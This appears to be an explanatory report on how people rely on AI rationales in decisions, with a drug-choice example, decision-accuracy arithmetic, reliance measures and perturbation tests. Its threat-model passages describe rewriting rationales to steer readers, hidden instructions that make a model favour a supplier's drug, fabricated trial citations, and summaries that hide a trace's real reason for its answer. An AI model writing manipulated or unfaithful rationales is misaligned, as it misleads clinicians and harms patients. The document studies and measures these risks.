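# Robustness of AI reasoning systems when people act on their explanations

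## What it means to act on an AI system's rationale

An AI reasoning system gives an answer together with a rationale, which is any text it presents as the reasons for that answer. Most such systems today are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text. Doctors, loan officers and shoppers read these reasons before they treat a patient, reject an application or buy a product, so the wording can affect what they do even when the answer stays the same.

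In engineering, robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions change. AI researchers have mostly applied the word to a model's answers, calling a model robust if it still answers correctly after someone rewords the question, misspells it or tampers with it. That meaning is too narrow when a person acts on the answer and the reasons given for it, because her decision must also stay sound when conditions change. Her decision depends on both what she reads and how she reads it.

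### The drug-choice example

A clinician asks an AI system which lipid-lowering drug to prescribe. Her patient is a 68-year-old man who had a heart attack five years ago. He takes perindopril, metoprolol and aspirin and has no chest pain. His LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins mainly lower, is 2.9 mmol/L, and his triglycerides, another blood fat, are 5.9 mmol/L. The options are ezetimibe, atorvastatin, colestipol, rosuvastatin and fenofibrate.

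In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) took this case from a bank of Chinese medical exam questions for an experiment with medical students. The AI advice assigned 70% to atorvastatin and 30% to fenofibrate, with a paragraph of reasons. According to that paragraph, the man is at very high risk, his LDL cholesterol is "slightly above" a target of 1.8, statins have a proven benefit in such patients, and fenofibrate could follow if his triglycerides stay high.

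The choice between the two drugs depends on what the clinician wants to prevent. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, a review of the new US guidance by Sabouret, Mafrica and colleagues (2026), explains that statins, which include atorvastatin and rosuvastatin, are the foundation of drug treatment against further heart attacks. Fibrates such as fenofibrate have a clearer role when triglycerides are high enough to risk acute pancreatitis. Guidelines have disagreed about that level, and the review *Hypertriglyceridaemia* lists thresholds for starting drugs to prevent pancreatitis of 5.6 mmol/L in American guidance, 10 in European guidance and 11.3 in Endocrine Society guidance. This patient's level of 5.9 is just above the American threshold and well below the European one.

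A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Whoever runs it compares the system's top option with the key and records right or wrong. If the answer in the key is atorvastatin, they record a point for the system, but not the 70%, the reasons or the disagreement between guidelines.

The clinician comes away with the name of a drug, reasons that she may repeat to the patient, and some idea of how sure to be. She may also have picked up a false belief. An LDL cholesterol of 2.9 is about 60% over a target of 1.8, so "slightly above" describes it poorly. A clinician who absorbs the phrase could decide that her next patient with a reading of 2.9 is close enough to target to leave alone, and this would not change the benchmark score for atorvastatin.

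### From input to action

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, write the path from question to decision as a chain:

$$x \to \text{AI model} \to (\hat{y}, e) \to H \to y_h$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $e$ is the rationale, $H$ is the human who reads the answer and rationale, and $y_h$ is the human's decision. For the clinician, $x$ is the case as she typed it and $y_h$ is the prescription. Every step from input to decision can fail, and an outsider can cause the failure at several of them.

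| Link | Failure by accident | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The clinician mistypes a laboratory value or leaves out the heart attack. | Someone plants misleading text in a referral letter that the system reads. |
| Model | The model learned an outdated target, or it handles an unusual wording badly. | Someone corrupts the training data or retrains the model to favour one drug. |
| Answer and rationale | The drug is right and a reason is false, or the reasons have no connection with how the answer arose. | Someone rewrites the rationale in the software between the model and the screen. |
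| Person and action | The clinician skims, takes fluency for competence, or prescribes the wrong dose. | An attacker has no direct access here and must work through the text that she reads. |

Unlike the other links in the chain, the person acting on the rationale can correct earlier failures. A clinician who knows the guidelines may reject a wrong drug. The rationale is often the only thing on the screen that could prompt her to do so, but it can also lead her to drop a correct objection.

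Fan and colleagues study attacks that change only the rationale. In one of their scenarios, a clinical support tool's prompt templates and explanation style are configured centrally, so a single change affects every reader. In another, intermediary software intercepts and rewrites a financial assistant's explanations. In both, the attacker leaves the question, the options and the displayed answer untouched. The attack succeeds when a person keeps trusting a wrong prediction, whereas classical attacks on AI models succeed when the model changes its prediction.

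### Robust accuracy

Most research on robustness concerns the stretch of the chain from $x$ to $\hat{y}$, and its standard measure comes from image classification. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy as the fraction of test items on which a model predicts the correct class under every change from a permitted set. In notation that also fits text, let $x_i$ be one of $n$ test items, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $\Delta(x_i)$ the set of permitted versions of the item, including the original. For a model $f$,

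$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,f(x') = y_i \ \text{for every } x' \in \Delta(x_i)\,\big].$$

The term after the summation sign is 1 if the model answers every version of the item correctly and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a tester has ten drug cases and writes each in five wordings. The model gets five cases right in every wording, three right in all but one wording, and two wrong in every wording. Robust accuracy counts only the cases it gets right in every wording, so it is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Average accuracy over all fifty wordings is 37 out of 50, or 74%. If the three single failures all occur on rewordings, accuracy on the original questions is 80%. An average suits changes that nobody chooses, such as ordinary image corruptions, for which Croce and colleagues use one. Robust accuracy is the better guide when someone may be searching for a wording that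 fails.

The permitted changes must not alter the correct answer, which takes some care to ensure with text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as preserving correct behaviour under changes that are small, keep the meaning or are grammatically admissible, and its definition depends on first choosing which changes to admit. For medical questions, *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025) suggests rephrased symptoms, spelling mistakes and superfluous clauses. In the drug case, writing "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction" is harmless. Changing the triglycerides from 5.9 to 5.5 is also a small edit, but it takes the patient below the American threshold of 5.6 and may change the best treatment, so a tester who admits it could penalise a model for correctly changing its answer.

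Testers usually cannot try every permitted change. Croce and colleagues note that computing robustness exactly is generally intractable, so in practice testers search for a change that breaks the model. Finding one proves a weakness, but a poor search may miss changes that would break the model, so the published number is an upper bound on its robustness. Other methods prove a lower bound, which is often well below the true figure.

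Robust accuracy also differs from consistency. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical models that answer questions about images, counts a "flip" whenever any paraphrase of a question gets a different answer. A model that answers fenofibrate to every wording of the drug case never flips, but if the correct answer is atorvastatin, it scores zero for robust accuracy on that item. Because each extra paraphrase is another chance to flip, *PSF-Med* also reports the share of individual question-paraphrase pairs that get different answers.

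The larger omission is that the formula has no term for $e$, $H$ or $y_h$. A model could score 100% while giving a false reason for every answer. An attacker who rewrites the rationale but leaves the answer alone would not change the score.

### Three kinds of rationale

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model produces before its answer. A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes for an existing answer.

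A trace comes before the answer and so can influence it, though the order alone does not prove that it did. A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer, so it cannot have influenced the answer and is at best an accurate reconstruction of how the system reached it. If the clinician reads "atorvastatin" and types "why not rosuvastatin?", the reply is post-hoc, even if it reads like a record of earlier deliberation.

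Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold their models' reasoning traces and show users what seems to be a condensed version. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 gives users access to the trace itself.

Summarizing a reasoning trace can remove important content. For example, a trace might alternate between recommending a statin and a fibrate, then settle on the statin because it is usually the expected answer to exam questions of this type. A summary might keep the cardiology but omit the remark about exams, and the clinician reading it would have no way to tell that the one line that should have worried her was missing.

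### Soundness, faithfulness and plausibility

A rationale is sound if its medical statements are true and support the answer. The atorvastatin rationale is weak on both counts. It gives a target of 1.8 mmol/L for a man at very high risk, but the 2026 US guideline, as Sabouret and colleagues describe it, sets the goal for such patients below 55 mg/dL, or about 1.4 mmol/L. Whether the statement counts as true therefore depends on which guideline the checker uses, and from which year. The rationale also never mentions rosuvastatin, so its reasons support using a statin better than they support choosing atorvastatin in particular.

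*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) includes a warning from the researcher Camburu against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer, which exists independently of any model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that plausibility does not imply that the answer is right or that the explanation is faithful.

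A rationale can be sound but unfaithful. Suppose the model names atorvastatin because its training text contained this exam question and its answer key. The rationale cites the heart attack, the LDL cholesterol and the benefits of statins. These are good reasons for a statin, but none of them produced the answer. This patient is not harmed, but the next one may be if he differs from the exam question and his clinician assumes that the system takes account of a history of heart attack.

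A rationale can also be faithful but unsound. Suppose the system chooses fenofibrate for the reason it gives, which is that the patient's triglycerides are far out of range and lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks. Trials do not support that general claim. In one trial that Sabouret and colleagues discuss, the related drug pemafibrate lowered triglycerides in patients with diabetes but did not improve cardiovascular outcomes. A clinician who knows this can discard the answer because the faithful rationale lets her see the bad reason behind it.

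A rationale is worrying when it is plausible but neither sound nor faithful. Suppose a rationale cites, in the tone of a specialist's letter, a trial in which fenofibrate halved the rate of second heart attacks. No such trial exists, and the system gave its answer because of a hidden instruction to favour one supplier's product. Jacovi and Goldberg give a legal parallel in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

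The three properties also need different checks. An informed reader can test soundness against a guideline or a textbook, and researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers, but reading an explanation does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these make different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes.

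*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models in particular tend to give plausible-sounding explanations, because they learn from human writing to produce human-like answers. It adds that further training on people's ratings may work against faithfulness. This argument is about incentives in training and does not establish how unfaithful any particular rationale is.

### Trust, reliance and manipulation

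A person relies on an AI system when she adopts its answer in her own decision. Reliance is therefore a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people to report it. People's reliance doesn't always match their trust. For example, a clinician may say in a survey that she distrusts AI tools but still, at the end of a long shift, prescribe what one suggests.

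Overreliance means adopting the system's answer when it is wrong, while appropriate reliance means adopting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. To tell reliance from coincidence, a researcher needs to know what the person would have done alone, since a clinician who agrees with advice to prescribe atorvastatin may have already chosen it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) therefore uses two measures based on the physician's unaided answer. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians who were initially wrong adopt correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often those who were initially right reject incorrect advice. Someone who accepts all advice scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second, so the rate of agreement alone is a poor measure of judgement.

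Wrong advice can come from honest error or from manipulation, which is a deliberate change by someone other than the user to the input, the model or the rationale in order to steer the user's decision. A recommendation of fenofibrate is an honest error if the model learned a mistaken rule. It is manipulation if a supplier adjusted the model to recommend the supplier's own drug, though the clinician may see identical words in both cases. Testing has to treat the two differently because honest errors occur at some average rate, whereas a manipulator can pick the patients, the wording and the moment that make readers least likely to notice.

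### Four candidate requirements

Researchers and regulators might ask for any of four properties in a system whose reasons people act on. How much each property would improve decisions depends on how often the system is wrong and how often people follow it when it is wrong. Simple arithmetic can express this relation exactly.

- A stable answer. The recommended drug should stay the same when the clinician rewords the case, and it should change when a clinically important fact changes.
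- A sound rationale. Its statements should be true, and they should favour the chosen drug over the other options on the list.
- A faithful rationale. If the text presents the heart attack as decisive, the heart attack should have affected the answer. This would let the clinician judge whether the same process will serve her next patient.
- A rationale that looks different when the answer is wrong. Gaps, hedges or visible contradictions could prompt her to check. Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented example that this does not require faithfulness: a system highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would decide better, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. A manipulator who learned the pattern could, of course, highlight meaningful words every time.

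## A formal account of decisions made with AI advice

A benchmark score is one of five numbers that determine how often a person decides correctly with an AI system's help. The other four describe how often she accepts the system's answers and how well she judges cases herself. Two systems with the same score can therefore lead to very different decisions, and sometimes the system with the lower score leads to better ones.

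### The decision-accuracy formula

Let $p$ be the system's accuracy. The user adopts a right answer without checking it with probability $a_c$, and a wrong one with probability $a_w$. Otherwise, she works the case out herself, and her accuracy is $h_c$ when the system is right and $h_w$ when it is wrong.

$$\text{decision accuracy} = p\,[a_c + (1-a_c)h_c] + (1-p)(1-a_w)h_w$$

When the system is right, the clinician prescribes correctly if she adopts its answer or reaches the same answer alone. When the system is wrong, she has to reject its answer and also find the right drug.

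Suppose $h_c = 0.6$ and $h_w = 0.5$. If she sees only a drug's name, she adopts 70% of the system's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. She is then correct in 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88% of the cases the system gets right, and in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of those it gets wrong. With a system that is right 80% of the time, her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 76.4%. With a system that is right half the time, it is 59%.

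Now the system adds a rationale that persuades her to adopt the answer in two thirds of the cases where she would otherwise have checked, whether the answer is right or wrong. She adopts 90% of right answers, up from 70%, and 80% of wrong ones, up from 40%. She is then correct in 96% of the cases the system gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong.

| Who or what decides | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 0.5$ |
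|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 58% | 55% |
| System alone | 80% | 50% |
| Clinician with the answer only | 76.4% | 59% |
| Clinician with the answer and a persuasive rationale | 78.8% | 53% |
| Clinician who can always tell whether the answer is right | 90% | 75% |

The rationale improves decisions made with the more accurate system and worsens those made with the less accurate one. At $p = 0.5$, the clinician would do better with no system than with this system and its rationale.

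The same formula shows how a benchmark can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a system scores only 75%, but its rationales make its errors easy to spot, so she adopts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is then about 83%, compared with 78.8% when she uses the system that scores 80% and persuades her equally often whether it is right or wrong.

The formula treats every wrong prescription as equally harmful. The example also holds $h_c$ and $h_w$ fixed, though a good rationale might teach the clinician something she uses even when she rejects the answer, and a bad one might confuse her.

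### The break-even point

Let $G$ be the gain in her accuracy from adding the rationale when the system is right, and $L$ the loss when the system is wrong. The net effect is $pG - (1-p)L$, so the rationale helps when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

In the example, $G$ is 0.96 − 0.88 = 0.08 and $L$ is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, which gives a break-even accuracy of 0.20/0.28, or 0.714. Khanna and colleagues measured a gain of 6.3 percentage points and a loss of 4.9 among medical students, which implies a break-even accuracy of about 44%, well below their system's accuracy of 73%.

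Making a rationale more persuasive can leave its break-even point unchanged. Suppose the rationale leads her to adopt the answer on a share $r$ of the occasions when she would otherwise have checked it, whether the answer is right or wrong. Then $G = r(1-a_c)(1-h_c)$ and $L = r(1-a_w)h_w$, where $a_c$ and $a_w$ are the adoption rates without the rationale, and $r$ cancels from the break-even point, $L/(G+L)$. A larger $r$ makes the rationale more helpful when accuracy is above 0.714 and more harmful when it is below. To lower the break-even point, a designer has to make the rationale more persuasive when the answer is right than when it is wrong. If $L$ falls to zero, the rationale helps at any accuracy above zero.

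The break-even point also depends on how often the clinician is right when the system is wrong. Averages published by Khanna and colleagues imply that participants' first answers were right about 60% of the time when the AI was right but only about 30% of the time when it was wrong, apparently because the same questions were hard for both. Lowering $h_w$ from 0.5 to 0.3 in the worked example moves the break-even point from 0.714 to 0.6, because a clinician who would usually have been wrong anyway loses little by following a wrong answer.

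### Cases chosen by an attacker

Average accuracy is the right figure for $p$ when cases arrive by chance, but not when an attacker chooses them. In the earlier example of ten drug cases, the model answered 80% correctly in their original wording but only 50% when someone could pick the worst of five wordings for each case. A hospital that tested the model on the original wordings would conclude that the rationale helps, because decisions are correct 78.8% of the time with it and 76.4% without it. When an attacker controls the wording, the rationale hurts, and decisions are correct 53% of the time with it and 59% without it.

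Much less interference is enough to cancel the benefit. If an attacker can make the system wrong in 11% of cases, its accuracy falls from 80% to about 71%, the break-even point. In the cases the attacker targets, $p$ is zero and the clinician's accuracy is $(1-a_w)h_w$, which is 30% without the rationale and 10% with it.

An attacker can also look for patients about whom clinicians know little, which lowers $h_w$, or rewrite the rationale to raise $a_w$ without changing $p$. To measure how well decisions hold up under attack, a tester needs to estimate $a_w$ and $h_w$ on the cases an attacker would pick, because their averages over ordinary cases may be very different.

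### How readers weigh a persuasive rationale

The example simply assumed that a rationale raises both adoption rates. Khanna and colleagues offer a model of why it would. The clinician begins with a probability for each of $n$ drugs. The system, whose accuracy $\mu$ she knows, recommends one of them. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, then gives

$$\text{new odds on the recommended drug} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\mu(n-1)}{1-\mu}.$$

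With five drugs and an accuracy of 0.73, the multiplier is 10.8. If she first gave atorvastatin a 30% chance, the recommendation should raise that to 82%.

The quality of the rationale should change her belief further only if it differs between right and wrong answers. If rationales as good as this one accompanied right answers twice as often as wrong ones, she should double the odds. If they were equally common with both, she should ignore the quality. Khanna and colleagues propose that readers instead multiply the odds by $\exp(\lambda q)$, where $q$ is the perceived quality of the rationale, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the reader's susceptibility to it. If $\lambda q$ is 0.69, the extra multiplier is 2, and her belief in atorvastatin rises from 82% to 90%, whether or not it is the right drug.

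To detect this extra weight, they calculate how accurate a perfect Bayesian would have to believe the system is to change their estimate as much as the participant did. In their example, a reader goes from 30% to 85%. They say this implies an accuracy of about 85%, but their formula gives 77%, which is 4 points above the true figure of 73%, not 12.

The model rests on four assumptions, and the experiment gives some grounds for doubting each of them.

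- When the system errs, it picks each wrong drug equally often. In the lipid case, however, it gave its remaining 30% to fenofibrate and nothing to colestipol, so its errors probably cluster on tempting alternatives.
- The system's errors are unrelated to the reader's. The 60% and 30% figures above contradict this.
- The reader knows the system's accuracy. The instructions told participants only that it was above 70%. Someone who reasonably guessed 80% would count as over-relying.
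- Rationales are on average equally good for right and wrong answers. Nobody rated them in the experiment, so it contains no direct measurement of $q$ or of $\lambda$.

The whole explanation depends on the assumption of equal quality. Khanna and colleagues defend it by arguing that a language model writes its reasons from what it observes, without access to the truth. That doesn't quite establish the assumption, because when the system picks the wrong drug for a patient, what it observes about that patient may also support the drug less strongly, and an alert reader could notice.

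Their data on belief changes are ambiguous. Adding a rationale raised the probability participants gave the recommended drug by a further 0.077 when the advice was wrong and 0.023 when it was right, but right advice had already brought many of them close to certainty, so their probabilities had less room to rise. A crude conversion of their average implied accuracies into the model's multiplier gives roughly 1.4 for right advice and 1.2 for wrong advice, which suggests that the rationales may have been slightly more persuasive when the advice was right.

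*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides a separate check, from an experiment with advice that combined several kinds of data. Explanations had a similar effect on how often people followed right and wrong advice, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.39). But the margin of error is wide enough that the effect on the odds of following advice could differ by more than half between right and wrong answers. Assuming that explanations are equally persuasive for right and wrong advice is reasonable for now. I would not treat this as an established property of language models, and neither experiment tests newer ones.

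### Measures of appropriate reliance

Most experiments record choices, not probabilities. A participant answers alone, sees the advice and answers again. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the two measures used in the physician study described earlier, relative AI reliance (RAIR) for wrong first answers and relative self-reliance (RSR) for right ones. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which exclude every case in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. If the clinician's willingness to adopt advice does not depend on her first answer, RAIR equals $a_c$ and RSR equals $1-a_w$. The persuasive rationale in the worked example therefore raises her RAIR from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers her RSR from 0.6 to 0.2.

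Reporting both RAIR and RSR shows a trade-off that overall accuracy would not. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only listed influential features, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

RAIR and RSR alone cannot show whether the rationale's gains outweigh its losses, because neither includes $p$. Per 100 patients at $p = 0.8$, the clinician is initially wrong and the advice right for 32, while she is initially right and the advice wrong for 10. With the rationale, she gets 6.4 more of the 32 right and 4 more of the 10 wrong, a net gain of 2.4 correct decisions. At $p = 0.5$, the same changes in RAIR and RSR produce a net loss of 6. Combining the two numbers without $p$ can also mislead. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of adopting right advice by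 the rate of adopting wrong advice. This ratio falls from 1.75 to about 1.13 when the clinician gets the rationale, even at $p = 0.8$, where her decisions improve.

Fok and Weld (2023) raise a more basic objection in *In Search of Verifiability*. They call such measures outcome-graded, because researchers classify a person's choice by its outcome. Suppose a lender receives two identical loan applications and the system predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. Following the advice then counts as appropriate for one loan and as overreliance for the other, although the lender had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which a person should follow the system if she can expect it to do better than she would, and her own judgment otherwise. By that standard, someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to a system that is right 99.999%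 of the time, even in the rare cases where it is wrong.

Some decisions have no agreed outcome to grade. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises this problem for personal and moral advice, and the disagreement between guidelines on triglycerides creates a milder version of it in medicine. Some wrong answers are also closer to correct than others. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* handles this in a numerical estimation task by crediting participants who switch to a less wrong answer, but it has no equivalent for multiple-choice questions.

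### Separating reliance from discrimination

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns the strategy-graded idea into a calculation. It starts from a contradiction in the usual definition of reliance, which also appears in the worked example. With the rationale and $p = 0.8$, the clinician loses 3.2 cases in 100 by rejecting right advice and 8 by accepting wrong advice, so she appears to rely on the system too much. Yet accepting all the advice would raise her score from 78.8% to 80%.

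Their solution separates how often a person follows the system from whether she follows it on the right cases. They define her reliance level as the probability that she chooses the system's answer when it differs from her own. Suppose that the clinician and the system disagree about 100 patients, and that exactly one of the two is right each time. The system is right for 45 of the 50 routine patients and 15 of the 50 unusual ones.

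1. The rational baseline is the score from always following the better adviser. The system is right about 60 patients and the clinician about 40, so the baseline is 60.
2. The rational benchmark is the score of someone who uses all the available information well. She follows the system on routine patients and herself on unusual ones, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right. Her reliance level is 50%.
3. The real clinician follows the system for 40 routine and 30 unusual patients, picking at random within each group. She gets 60 right on average. Her reliance level is 70%.
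4. The best possible score at a reliance level of 70% comes from following the system on all 50 routine patients and 20 unusual ones. That score is 72.

Good use of both advisers could have added 20 correct prescriptions to the baseline, but the clinician gained none of them. She lost 8 (40%) because she followed the system too often, which Guo and colleagues call the reliance loss. She lost the other 12 (60%) because she followed it on the wrong patients, which they call the discrimination loss.

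Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so designers would not have fixed the main problem by generally warning people to trust the AI less.

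These estimates depend heavily on the benchmark, which is hard to calculate when every case is a unique piece of text. If researchers assume that a rational person could have foreseen every recorded outcome, they credit her with foreseeing chance events. In the example of 100 patients, the benchmark would rise from 80 to 100, and the discrimination loss from 60% to 75% of the total. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this method gives only an upper bound. They used it for their main results and report that a more conservative method, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions. Their framework also limits the person to two choices, her own first answer or the system's. It would not cover a clinician who first chose fenofibrate, read the system's case for atorvastatin and settled on rosuvastatin.

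Measuring reliance may also change it. Guo and colleagues found in another reanalysis, of predictions about whether defendants would be rearrested, that people's reliance was closer to the ideal when they had to answer before seeing the advice. RAIR and RSR require this first answer, so experiments that use them may understate how badly people rely on advice in workplaces where they see it immediately.

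Explanations have no value for the ideal decision-maker in this framework. Guo and colleagues reason that an explanation only restates information from the case and the system's answer, both of which she has already used perfectly. This is plausible for highlighted words, but less so for a language model's rationale, which may include a hedge that reflects the model's uncertainty. Real clinicians also do not extract everything from a case, so an explanation that contains nothing new can still save them work.

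### The verifiability argument

Fok and Weld argue that explanations let a person and an AI system outperform either one alone only to the extent that they help the person verify the system's answer. In their clearest example, a system claims that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must trust the claim or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and spend her effort only on mazes where the drawn path runs through a wall. Many other problems in computer science have solutions that are faster to check than to find.

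In the decision-accuracy formula, perfect verification means $a_c = 1$ and $a_w = 0$, so the formula reduces to $p + (1-p)h_w$. Fok and Weld work through a case in which the system is right 10% of the time and would look useless on a benchmark. With its help, a person who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and one who is right 50% of the time alone reaches 55%.

Most explanations don't let a reader verify the answer the way the drawn path does. A system that classifies film reviews might highlight the phrases that most influenced it, but those phrases can be positive even when the review is negative overall, so reading them isn't enough to verify the classification. If a system instead highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace, the reader can confirm where he was born. The same style of explanation can therefore succeed in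 one task and fail in another. Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, since a reader can check a proof without knowing whether the system found its answer that way.

A table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments supports the argument. Explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence.

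The atorvastatin rationale falls between the maze and the film review. A clinician can quickly check the patient's LDL cholesterol against a guideline. But she cannot confirm from the text that atorvastatin is the best of the five drugs, because the text never discusses rosuvastatin. Fok and Weld describe a similar maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They predict that drawing the path to one exit will not help much, but drawing the shortest path to each exit will. By analogy, the clinician needs a comparison of all five drugs.

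The table is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were public, and they give no independent measure of how hard an answer is to check. Without that measure, researchers can easily call an explanation verifiable because it worked. In a convincing test, researchers would first rate how hard the answers are to check, or time the checking, and then predict which explanations will help.

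The claim is also only about beating both the person and the system, and a rationale can improve decisions without doing that. In the worked example, the persuasive rationale raises the clinician's accuracy from 76.4% to 78.8% without any verification, which is still below the system's 80%. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can raise accuracy in this way when the AI is better than the person. They also allow that an explanation can help by exposing an obvious flaw, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung.

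Even a checkable rationale helps only if the person checks it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the AI's explanations more also reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. These correlations were small and do not show causation, but they fit the worry that many people read an explanation instead of the evidence. If so, a manipulator who invents a clinical trial only needs to make the citation look checkable.

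## Tests of whether answers and rationales survive altered inputs

Testers can measure the system's accuracy $p$, one term of the decision-accuracy formula, without recruiting clinicians. They can also measure how far $p$ falls when someone alters the question and check whether the system's reasons still hold up, though most published tests check only the answers.

### How a perturbation test works

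In a perturbation test, a tester alters a question in ways that should not matter and compares the system's responses.

1. Give the system the original case and keep both the answer and the rationale.
2. Write altered versions. One rephrases the history, another lists the five drugs in a different order, and a third adds that the patient's brother keeps bees. In a fourth, the user responds to "atorvastatin" with "Are you sure?"
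3. Check that atorvastatin is still the best answer in every version.
4. Run each version several times, because a model can answer identical text differently on different runs.
5. Compare each answer with the key, and separately check whether each rationale is true and supports its answer.

Some useful tests alter the input in ways that should change the answer. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) sorts changes to arithmetic problems by what must stay fixed. Rewording a problem or adding an irrelevant fact preserves the answer, while changing the numbers preserves the method but requires a new answer. A model that has memorised a published problem may answer a reworded version correctly but still give the old answer when the numbers change. If a tester removes an image needed to answer the question, the system should say that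 it is missing.

The answer and the rationale need separate scores on the same items. Suppose a system's answers are right on 80% of altered cases and its rationales are sound on 75%. Both could be true of anywhere from 55% to 75% of cases, depending on how the failures overlap. To find out how often a right answer comes with a sound rationale, the tester has to count four outcomes. Here they are for the drug case, assuming the system chose atorvastatin in the original version.

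| | Rationale sound | Rationale unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Answer kept | Atorvastatin, because statins lower the risk of another heart attack. | Atorvastatin, because the patient has diabetes. (The case does not mention diabetes.) |
| Answer changed | Fenofibrate, because his triglycerides are above the American threshold for preventing pancreatitis. | Fenofibrate, because a trial found that it halves the rate of heart attacks. (No such trial exists.) |

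Running a benchmark on altered inputs shows how often the system's answers change from right to wrong, but not whether its rationales are sound. A right answer with an unsound rationale counts as a success. The two fenofibrate answers also count the same, although one gives a true reason that a clinician can weigh against the risk of another heart attack.

### Irrelevant text

Adding irrelevant text to a question can make a model answer incorrectly. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) added phrases without content to the questions given to an early question-answering system. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.3% when the phrases contained words the system had learned to treat as cues, but only to 27.1% when they did not. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) found that irrelevant quantities in maths problems misled language models, which used the extra numbers in their solutions.

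*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes CatAttack, the best-known test on reasoning models. The researchers looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any maths problem, and chose three: advice about saving money, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a wrong number. On 225 problems, DeepSeek R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%.

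That tripling is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences produced a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of error, three attempts would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time even if the sentences had no effect. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so chance alone would probably produce a lower rate, but the paper does not make clear whether its baseline allows for the extra attempts. The results for single sentences are more informative. The suggested number doubled R1's error rate, and the financial advice multiplied it by 1.7. The sentence about cats had no effect on R1, although the abstract reports that it more than doubled a model's errors. With 225 problems, a doubling from 1.5% means about three or four additional errors.

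Rajeev and colleagues also showed why testers must check that an altered question still has the same answer. They solved by hand the altered problems that had apparently misled R1 during their search. Only 60% had kept their original meaning, and R1 had answered about 80% of those incorrectly, so roughly half of the apparent failures were real.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of adding whole documents and conversations instead of single sentences. It covers 11 datasets, including maths, science, document search and customer service. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 with no added text. Its average fell to 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated earlier conversation and 48.0 with a text written to resemble the question.

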